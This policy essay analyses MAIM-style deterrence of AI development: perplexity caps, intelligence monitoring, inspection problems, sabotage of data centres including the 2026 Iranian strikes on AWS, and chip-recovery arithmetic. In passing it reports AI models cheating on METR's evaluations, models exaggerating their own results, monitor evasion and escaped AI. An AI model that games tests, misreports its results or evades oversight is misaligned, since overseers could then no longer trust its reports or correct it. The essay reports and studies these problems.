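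Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its loss and perplexity are

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing at random among eight options. A lower perplexity is better. Labs usually measure it after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

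Perplexity has a clear advantage over recursion as a red line. It falls gradually as AI improves, so the parties can set a limit at any number they like, without having to agree on when assisted research becomes autonomous. It has also kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica notes.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises loss as a research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a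 lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks a lab could worsen its loss figure with almost no effort, without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. A lab might cheat more subtly by training the model to halve the probability it gives every correct token and move the other half to symbols that never occur. This would double the model's perplexity, and the lab could reverse the change with a simple correction.

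Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities. But Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have ordinary technical reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train its models to do something other than predict the next token.

Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Besides loss, he proposes tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

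Pachocki himself had admitted several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing labs and the neglect of progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway as one part of a slowdown. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a recursion could begin without anyone breaking the perplexity limit, and the limit would fail MIRI's first condition.

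A government threatening sabotage faces a larger difficulty in getting access to a rival's measurements. Pachocki and Kaplan discuss numbers that each lab would measure on its own models. A foreign intelligence service can't calculate the perplexity of an unreleased model unless it steals the model or the lab's records. Even evaluators who have a lab's permission struggle to measure capability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and had access to the model's raw reasoning. Its estimate of Sol's ability at software tasks still depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which METR detected more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

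### What shows from outside

During the Cold War, states could count each other's missiles. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, note that AI progress has no such visible indicators because it lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. But outsiders can estimate how much compute a country has and where it is from satellite images, electricity use and chip sales, because data centers are large and hot and draw a great deal of power.

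The estimates are rough, as Epoch AI's wide range for Horinger showed. The purpose of a computation is harder to determine, because it can't be inferred from the building's roof.

| What the threatening state wants to know | What it can learn from outside | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute the rival has | A rough total, from satellite images, power supply and chip sales | Which chips are installed and working |
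| Whether a site is busy | Heat and power use | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| What a training run is for | Very little | Code, data and logs |
| How capable the newest model is | Tests of released models | Tests of unreleased models |
| How much of the research AI does | Company statements | Records of who or what did each task |

The last row matters most for MAIM because it describes the red line, but it is also where satellites help least. A recursion would involve running thousands of copies of an AI researcher, so from above its data center might look much like one running a chatbot for millions of customers.

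Anthropic has proposed publishing figures for this row. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. The company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That would help a rival government only if it trusted the evaluators, and would cover only the companies that took part.

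### Arnold's four problems

In his AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case that MAIM requires too much of intelligence agencies.

Arnold first questions MAIM's reliance on compute, chips and data centers as indicators. He thinks they can mislead unless agencies also track new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. His main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost considerably less than comparable American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by it.

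Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence on the other side, a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. But that correlation spans fifteen orders of magnitude. It shows that a model with a million times more compute will be better, but it doesn't help much in comparing two projects of similar size.

A recent disclosure strengthens Arnold's point. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. On those assumptions, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, and Colossus 2 in under three days. A racing state could fit such a run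 into the schedule of a known data center, without building anything new that a satellite could detect.

Compute is still a useful indicator. The experiments behind a model can take far more compute than its final training run, and so could running the thousands of AI researchers in a recursion. A country's total compute is therefore some guide to what it could attempt, but a very poor guide to what it is attempting this month.

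Arnold's next concern is that a lab might achieve a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival understood what was happening. A government that saw hints of this would have to either wait for better information or attack based on what it had. Arnold doubts that spies and inspections could keep up with a takeoff lasting days or hours. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a takeoff to take much longer, as described above, but information can also lag by months. For example, the public didn't learn about Anthropic's August model until December, though Chinese intelligence may have known sooner.

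The number of developers also makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, each spread to some degree over several sites, and a few more in Europe. Any of them could develop a new method, but far fewer places have enough chips to use it at scale, which makes monitoring more manageable than the number of labs suggests.

He also thinks China can see American projects more easily than the United States can see Chinese ones. American labs have had lax security, while Chinese labs operate in a closed political system with strong counterintelligence and close ties to the state. The United States can learn something from the models that some Chinese firms release openly, but little about what those firms are working on now. MAIM relies on each side being able to see the other. If China sees American projects clearly while the United States has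 to guess, the threats are no longer equal, and the United States is more likely to act on a mistake.

Finally, the spying itself can cause trouble, because a government could use the same break-in to learn how close its rival is to superintelligence and to get there first, and the victim has no good way of knowing which was the aim. Each side also has reason to hide its work and to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced, so a report that a rival is far behind would be weak evidence that it is.

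Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs endanger any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates these problems, but it helps less with enforcement, because a state can't use threats to enforce a limit if it can't tell whether a rival has crossed it.

### Why most alarms could be false

Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. How often this would happen depends partly on the quality of the intelligence and also on how rare violations are, a factor that is easier to overlook.

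Suppose an agency checks a rival's AI program 1,000 times, and a forbidden recursion is under way during 20 of those checks. The agency raises an alarm in 90% of the cases with a violation and 10% of the cases without one. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

It will catch 18 of the 20 violations and raise false alarms in 98 of the 980 innocent cases, so about 84% of its 116 alarms will be false.

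Catching more violations hardly helps, because 83% of the agency's alarms would be false even if it caught all 20. It needs to reduce the number of innocent cases that look guilty, as the table shows. In every row, the agency catches 90% of violations.

| Chance that a violation is under way | Innocent cases that set off an alarm | Alarms that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 84% |
| 2% | 1% | 35% |
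| 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 31% |

The detector in the last row is the same as in the first, but the government thinks its rival is ten times more likely to cheat, so it would take the same alarm much more seriously. The decision to attack could therefore depend largely on how suspicious leaders already were.

Agencies can check an alarm against a second source. If that source had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, an alarm from both would be wrong only 38% of the time. But sources are often wrong for the same reason. A national cloud service, for example, would increase chip purchases, construction and power use at once, and each increase would seem to confirm the others.

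Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If each check of an innocent rival had a 10% chance of a false alarm, independent of the other checks, an agency that checked every three months for five years would have an 88% chance of at least one.

A government might still decide to attack. The first row has 98 false alarms for every 18 real ones, so if sabotage always worked, attacking on every alarm would make sense when missing a recursion was more than about five and a half times as bad as attacking an innocent project. Leaders who think a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence could easily believe that. Mistaken attacks would then be a foreseeable result of the policy, and any of them might start a war.

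Nuclear negotiators faced a version of this problem in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

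### How to get inspectors in

Inspectors could greatly reduce false alarms by looking at what a training run is for. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to admit inspectors, because a state that refuses risks being attacked on suspicion. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threatening state needs inspections to tell when its rival has crossed the line that would trigger an attack, but it is supposed to get those inspections by threatening to attack.

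The only solution Abecassis sees is to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival grants access. He calls this blackmail, says it appears to have no precedent, and warns that information obtained under such pressure would need very close scrutiny.

The problem is less circular than he suggests. A threat doesn't require perfect knowledge, and espionage already provides some. If a racing state believes its rival might act on partial information, even an innocent project is in danger, so the state has a reason to prove the project is innocent. Refusing inspectors is also easy to observe, so the threatening state could treat a refusal as the red line.

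That would solve the monitoring problem by punishing secrecy, but states have many reasons for secrecy. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors during the 1990s helped convince Washington that Iraq still had weapons programs, but American forces found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

The inspected state also has good reason to worry, because an inspector who can establish that a lab isn't running a recursion will probably learn how its best models work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this problem is especially bad for AI because its civilian and military uses are often identical, so anyone checking for military uses would have to look deep into civilian ones.

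Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector. It would read the code and commands at the site, then issue either a report stripped of secrets or just a yes-or-no verdict on whether the facility was building destabilizing models. The host could restrict the system's output to that verdict, whereas a human inspector can't forget what he has seen.

They call the idea speculative, and Arnold objects to basing a deterrence system on tools that don't yet exist. The host would have to be sure that the machine sent nothing else back to the other side, and the other side would have to be sure that the host hadn't tampered with the machine or fed it false records. Both would also need to trust its judgment, and the models that Owen and Bye tested exaggerated their own results. In addition, any inspector can examine only the sites it knows about.

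A less ambitious answer is to build transparency in stages. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can start with what each country can find out alone and grow into a system of international checks. Kreps likewise describes transparency as a series of verifiable steps, beginning with measures such as tracking compute and energy use, which don't require anyone to enter a lab. She adds that a state that opens up first may be at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't follow.

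Daley describes what an early stage might look like. The United States and China would announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and the chips involved would produce records that are hard to falsify. An office run by both countries would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something didn't match. Both sides could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

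The threshold is hard to choose. By McCandlish's figures, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of this year's Claude models, but a much lower one would cover many training runs of no strategic interest. Daley doubts that better monitoring would make the bargain easier, because analysis that can detect more violations can also reveal more secrets from the same records.

He thinks such a deal is plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that believed it was ahead and expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. That is the state MAIM most needs to restrain, and only the fear of sabotage would still give it a reason to negotiate.

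## How much delay an attack on data centers would cause

Sabotage can restrain a racing state only if it would delay the state's AI work considerably. The delay depends on what the attack destroys. A trained model is a file, so its developers can keep copies in several places. Chips are scarce, and replacements have to be manufactured. Researchers would retain what they have learned after almost any attack on a building.

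Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on the chips, because the sites that hold them are few, poorly secured and hard to bury. Critics point to saved copies of the models and the number of sites an attacker would have to reach. Both could be right, since an attack might destroy many chips but leave the models almost intact. The delay would then depend on how quickly the state could get new chips.

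### Covert sabotage of a training run

The mildest sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder is secret interference with a project, such as degrading a model during training. According to MIRI's essay, this would probably achieve little. Developers follow a model's performance closely throughout pretraining, so they would probably notice a problem long before the end. They also save copies of the model as they go and can return to the last one they trust.

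The developers would lose the training done since the last copy of the model saved before the sabotage began, plus however long they needed to find and fix the fault. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, the developers save a copy every day, and sabotage begins on day 40. If they notice on day 45 and take a week to fix the problem, they lose about 12 days. If they notice only on day 80, they lose about 47. But interference mild enough to go unnoticed for 40 days may not do the model much harm, so the attacker has to accept doing less damage to stay hidden.

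Suspicion of further sabotage might slow a lab more than the damage itself. After finding one act of tampering, its engineers would have to wonder whether every other machine was compromised and whether sabotage had caused each disappointing experiment. There is no public evidence on how much time an AI lab would lose this way.

### Cyberattacks and the lesson of Stuxnet

An open cyberattack could delete models or damage equipment. Deletion is easier to guard against. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. A lab that keeps an offline copy could restore the model as soon as it had clean machines to run it on.

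Each extra copy is one more that a foreign spy could steal, so a lab worried mainly about theft would keep very few, even though keeping many would protect it better against sabotage.

The best-known cyberattack on equipment is Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. According to MIRI's essay, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, or roughly a thousand machines. Iran replaced them, and Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

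Abecassis expects a similar attack on AI hardware to face more obstacles. A country's AI chips come in different makes, and many organizations operate them, so one attack is unlikely to work on all the chips. Operators who saw the attack spreading could turn off the power. He concludes that the attack would probably cause a slowdown.

This argument is stronger for a country than for a single site. Nearly all of Horinger's chips are the same model, so the variety of chips that protects China as a whole gives that campus less protection. The operators could still switch the machines off, but that would also delay the project.

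### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Physical attacks on data centers were hypothetical in the MAIM debate until 2026. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain.

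Amazon, quoted by Fortune (2026), reported structural damage, power interruptions and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Water easily damages servers, so a strike can ruin machines that the explosion didn't reach.

AWS divides each of its data center regions into availability zones, separate sets of buildings meant to fail independently so that the region keeps running if one zone goes down. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the whole Bahrain region went offline in April after it lost a second zone.

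Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles on July 21. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported the next day that neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed an attack, and that there was no independent evidence for the claim. Two weeks later a CNN report, reprinted as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), treated the attack as fact and said that satellite images showed extensive damage to the site. But the report did not date the damage, and Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since the spring, so Iran's claim that the missiles destroyed the site remains unconfirmed.

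The same report counted at least five data centers attacked in the region, one of them an Iranian site hit by the United States.

By mid-September the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were "still mostly offline", according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Amazon was repairing them but had not said when it would finish, and it had told customers to move their data elsewhere.

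On September 15, Amazon announced that some of the losses were permanent. In the UAE, it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the region's three zones, and it was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, it had lost all data that customers kept only in that region, because the damage affected more zones than the backups could cover. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported the announcement as an admission that Amazon could not bring the affected sites back.

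Those statements appear to be Amazon's latest detailed update on the sites as of early December, nine months after the first strikes. The company promised more news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. It is replacing equipment in the UAE, but for Bahrain it has committed only to supporting customers in the long term.

### What the Gulf attacks say about an AI project

A small number of hits put large commercial sites out of service for most of a year, which is good evidence for MAIM's claim that data centers are easy to damage. Philip Wray, an insurance executive quoted in the CNN report, considers data centers little more than giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and thinks owners can't do much to protect them from bombs and drones.

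The critics can cite Amazon's statement that most affected customers had already moved, some by using backups, by the time it declared the losses permanent. The only data lost for good had no copy elsewhere, and a lab would have to be very careless to keep only one copy of a frontier model.

Amazon's customers could also move their work elsewhere, because the company runs data centers around the world. A state that was already using every available chip for one project would have no spare capacity. It would still have the model, but it would have to take chips from other users or wait for new ones.

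These sites ran commercial cloud services for banks, businesses and consumers. Their recovery time is a poor guide to a frontier AI project's, partly because such a project needs many more of the best chips and partly because its owner would be in a greater hurry. Amazon could earn money from the same customers elsewhere, and had little reason to rush expensive servers into a place that Iran might attack again. A government that thought it was months from superintelligence would accept much more risk and expense. The war and Amazon's commercial judgment therefore account for some of the nine months, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

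Iran also did not face the obstacles that the United States or China would face in attacking the other. It was already at war, and it fired at an American company's property in two small neighboring countries, within easy range. The attacks show what happens to a data center once a drone gets through, but they are weak evidence about whether the United States or China could reach enough sites deep inside the other's territory.

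The attacks may have delayed a project that they did not hit. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi, but still had not signed a lease by September, according to people who spoke to the Journal. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going as planned. Insurance for data centers has also become more expensive, and some insurers are refusing to cover certain risks. This kind of pressure affects private investors, but it would matter much less to a project that a government paid for and regarded as essential to its survival.

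### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

Mazarr argues that the basic threat in MAIM isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Epoch AI's figures give some support to the idea that there are many targets. Its smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Horinger would hold about 4% of that. Colossus 2 has less than 5% of the computing power that Nvidia will produce this year alone. Destroying either data center would leave almost all of that country's chips working.

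But an attacker may need to destroy only the chips the project uses. If a racing state runs its forbidden project at its largest data center, destroying that site stops the project until the state can move it. The state would have to take over other data centers, evict their users and adapt its software to the chips there. That could take weeks or many months, depending on how well it had prepared.

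A large training run would be harder to move than copies of a finished model. In a large run, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, which favors keeping them close together, although developers have learned to spread some runs across several sites. Separate copies of a finished model exchange much less data. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained it.

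A training run is the most concentrated target, but MAIM's preferred red line is an intelligence recursion, which is harder to target because a state could divide its automated researchers among dozens of ordinary data centers. They would still occasionally need to train new models, sometimes at a large site, but an attack on the largest site would not stop the rest of the research.

Cutting off a data center's electricity might not stop it quickly either. Colgan and colleagues studied how American authorities could shut down an AI that had escaped its owner's control. They describe two recent occasions when data centers lost grid power and kept running on backup power. Most of the other obstacles they found were legal, and a foreign attacker would not care about those, but backup power would still delay the shutdown until it ran out.

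### What it takes to bury or disperse a data center

After the Iranian attacks, the UAE began to rethink its plans for the Abu Dhabi campus, which would use 5 gigawatts of power, more than five times as much as Colossus 2's computing equipment. It had planned to put everything on one site of about 26 square kilometers. Sources told Reuters that the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. They were also looking at air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling.

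Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final decision, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was due to go ahead at its existing site with some added protection. Its exact location had not been public, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed it. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. If Iran could find it during construction, neither the United States nor China should expect to hide a site of that size from the other.

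Burying data centers is slow, but the expense may matter less than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reports estimates from Larry Hall, who owns a Kansas bunker company. Hall estimates that an underground, nuclear-hardened data center in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground. A shelter the size of an average data center might cost $200 million before adding power, cooling and servers. If a 1-gigawatt cluster needed 20 of these, the shelters would cost $4 billion, compared with a reported $30 billion for Stargate UAE. Some of that $4 billion would have been spent on ordinary buildings anyway.

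Time is a bigger obstacle, since Hall thinks an underground facility would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three for one above ground. Cooling, maintenance and later expansion are also harder underground. Most of his customers want something smaller than an average data center, so his estimates may well be too optimistic for a site that uses as much electricity as a city.

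AI changes a lot in three years, so a government would have to start digging well before it knew which chips it would install or whether it would need the protection. The excavation would also be visible to satellites, and a rival might decide to attack before the roof was on. Whether states should protect their sites this way is a separate dispute about the risk of war.

Copying data is far cheaper than storing it underground. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the least expensive protection is to keep copies in different regions. The Gulf attacks confirmed this for data. But a copy of a model is of little use without chips to run it, and spare chips are so expensive that few owners leave them idle.

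### Osirak, Natanz and Fordow

Attacks on nuclear programs have a longer history. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it and instead turned to enriching uranium in secret, with many more people and much more money. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large program that foreign intelligence agencies had mostly missed. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one.

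The attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor destroyed its target, but Iraq switched to another route to nuclear weapons that was harder to detect and did not depend on a single building. An AI developer might react similarly to the loss of a giant data center, by spreading its work over smaller sites and putting more effort into methods that need less compute. The next attack would then need better intelligence than the first.

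Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. In July 2020, an explosion, which Iran blamed on sabotage, wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz. Iranian officials then announced that they would build the replacement inside the nearby mountains.

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Fordow, where American aircraft used their heaviest conventional bombs. An early American intelligence assessment reportedly estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon soon estimated up to two years. The US government's estimates differed this much even though it had the world's best surveillance and had studied the target for well over a decade.

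One reason for the uncertainty was a stockpile of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. International inspectors had measured it before the attack but could not verify where it was afterwards. It had taken years to enrich and was small enough to move. A saved AI model is even easier to move, because its owners can send a copy over a network and keep the original.

The delay did not end the conflict. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again about eight months later, and in July 2026 Iran accused the United States of bombing Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction.

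Nuclear programs are probably easier to protect underground than AI projects. An enrichment plant uses little electricity, and one of Fordow's size can fit inside a mountain. A frontier data center needs hundreds of times as much power and has to get rid of the heat. Iran could also make its own centrifuges, while most countries can't make advanced AI chips. Both differences suggest that a successful attack on an AI project could do more lasting damage than one on a nuclear program, at least to a state that imports its chips.

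### How quickly a state could replace its chips

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the supply of new chips. The example is illustrative, and the shares destroyed are invented.

Let S be a state's total computing power before an attack. Suppose it gets all its chips from factories whose output doubles every T months and has done so for years. The total then doubles every T months too, and without an attack it would reach S × 2^(t/T) after t months. The state would therefore add S × (2^(t/T) − 1) in new chips during that time. An attack that destroys a fraction f leaves it with (1 − f) × S, so it is back to its old total when

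(1 − f) + (2^(t/T) − 1) = 1,

which gives

t = T × log₂(1 + f).

Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a state that lost 90% of its chips would regain its old total in about 8 months. If output doubled only every 24 months, it would need about 22 months. A state that lost all its chips would recover in one doubling time, because the chips made in that period would have as much computing power as all those made before. These estimates assume the state can still get new chips, without which it would never recover.

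The racing state may not need all its old compute. If the project requires only a share r of the old total, the delay is

t = T × log₂(r + f),

and there is no delay at all if r + f is 1 or less, because the surviving chips are enough.

| Share of chips destroyed | Share of the old total the project needs | Delay if output doubles every 9 months | Delay if output doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
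| 50% | All | 5 months | 14 months |
| 90% | All | 8 months | 22 months |
| 90% | Half | 4 months | 12 months |
| 90% | A quarter | 2 months | 5 months |
| 90% | A tenth | None | None |

The lower rows count against MAIM. If one project needed only a tenth of the country's chips, an attack on the scale that Mazarr thinks impossible without nuclear weapons would still leave enough for it to continue.

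By the same formula, China would have to destroy about 59% of all American AI chips to delay American AI by the six months in Delaney's second premise, assuming that output doubles every nine months and the project needs all of the country's compute. If the project needed only half the compute, destroying every chip in the country would delay it by about five months.

By the time the victim of a 90% loss had regained its original amount of compute, a rival that started level and wasn't attacked would have 1.9 times as much. That gap might decide a close race. In the nine-month case it shrinks quickly, and after two years the victim would have 86% as much compute as its rival and be about two months behind its own original schedule.

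These numbers rest on generous assumptions. The first two are that the chip factories keep working, which they might not in a war over Taiwan, and that the state keeps getting its usual share of their chips. The others are that the attacker strikes only once, and that the state can take chips from any owner and use them as well as the ones it lost.

The calculation also assumes that buildings and power are available. This is plausible because a state whose chip supply doubles every nine months must already be building sites for new chips, and it can use those instead of repairing the ruined ones. But if the attack also hit the unfinished sites, or if builders and suppliers stayed away until the war ended, the state would have nowhere to install the chips. Jones reports estimates that rebuilding from scratch above ground would take one and a half to three years, considerably longer than replacing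 the chips.

China doesn't fit the formula well, because it has imported or smuggled much of its compute. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Huawei's output with Chinese memory should double about every eight months between 2026 and 2028. Applying the formula to that growth rate would give a recovery time of about seven months after a 90% loss, which is too short because Huawei's output starts from a very low base. If China had lost 1.8 million of its 2 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, Huawei would make about 120,000 that year and 1 million in 2028 using only Chinese memory. If it made about 350,000 in 2027, it would have replaced fewer than 1.5 million by the end of 2028, and China would return to its old total only in early 2029. Other Chinese chipmakers, stockpiled foreign memory and further smuggling would shorten the recovery, but it would probably still take years.

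A state that depends on foreign chips has much more to fear from an attack than one that makes plenty of its own, because it would recover more slowly. As China's factories improve, it will become less vulnerable to a chip cut-off and also recover faster from sabotage. This makes sabotage threats a weaker substitute for export controls.

### Sabotage as a running cost

Abecassis has watched players try sabotage in tabletop exercises such as *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and AI companies in a crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.

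He calls this a limited sample, and he was writing in April 2025. The exercises are also better evidence about behavior than about damage, because whoever runs a game decides how much harm each attack does. A designer who thought data centers were fragile would get different results. Still, the players often chose sabotage and rarely stopped because of it.

If sabotage mainly slows a project down, the delay grows with the length of the project. For example, if constant interference cut a lab's pace by 30%, a year's work would take about 17 months. If both countries were slowed equally, neither would gain on the other, and the world would have a little longer to prepare.

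A delay of several months could matter a lot to a government that only wanted to cancel a rival's lead of similar length. Enforcing a limit is harder, because the rival can start again once it has enough chips. In the fast-growth example, a rival that lost nine-tenths of its chips could start again in about eight months, and the threatening state would have to be willing to attack again.

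## Whether the threat would be believed and obeyed

If an attack delays a rival's project by only a few months and the attacker then has to repeat it, a government needs a strong reason to launch the first one. The rival can make the same calculation when deciding how seriously to take the threat. A sabotage threat can therefore fail because the threatening state doesn't attack, or because the racing state fully expects an attack and carries on anyway.

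### Fear of retaliation

Attacking a nuclear-armed country risks a nuclear reply. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney cite the review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, though its wording was vaguer. It didn't mention AI data centers, and nobody outside the White House could say whether a president would count them, but a planner in Beijing would have to allow for the possibility. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

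China also lacks a good way to make a physical attack on the American mainland look limited. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, apparently can't deliver a strike that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear.

Threats of smaller attacks are more believable. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks nuclear and conventional forces strongly discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. But a limited or ambiguous attack below some threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous is hard to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when the stakes are low.

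But Mueller points out that an attack small enough to conceal will probably do limited damage. China would be most willing to launch attacks it could conceal, and an American lab could survive those most easily.

Domestic politics makes the larger attacks even harder. Missile strikes on civilian data centers are far outside accepted conduct, and a leader who ordered one would have to explain to the public and any allies why a company's computers were worth the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That's true, but governments adopted that doctrine after everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while MAIM requires leaders to accept the danger before anyone has demonstrated it.

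### What leaders in Washington and Beijing believe

Mueller's main argument is that a decision to attack depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what AI can do. MAIM could therefore fail because officials don't believe in superintelligence, or cause an attack because they believe in it too strongly.

In early 2026, Mazarr judged that neither side "seems to be thinking this way". American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese official thinking described a gradual contest in which using AI across the economy mattered as much as having the best model. Chinese experts also expected openly released models to win China influence abroad, and few of them saw a moment of strategic defeat approaching.

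The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

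The essay only partly weakens Mazarr's reading, because he was discussing whether Chinese leaders feared falling behind the United States, while the essay warns about AI that nobody controls. A government could have the second fear without the first. Either could motivate sabotage, since a runaway American system would endanger China too. But a government worried mainly about loss of control also has an obvious reason to negotiate, because the United States shares the danger. The essay's publication in a party journal is good evidence that the idea has become respectable in Beijing, but weak evidence that anyone there is planning attacks.

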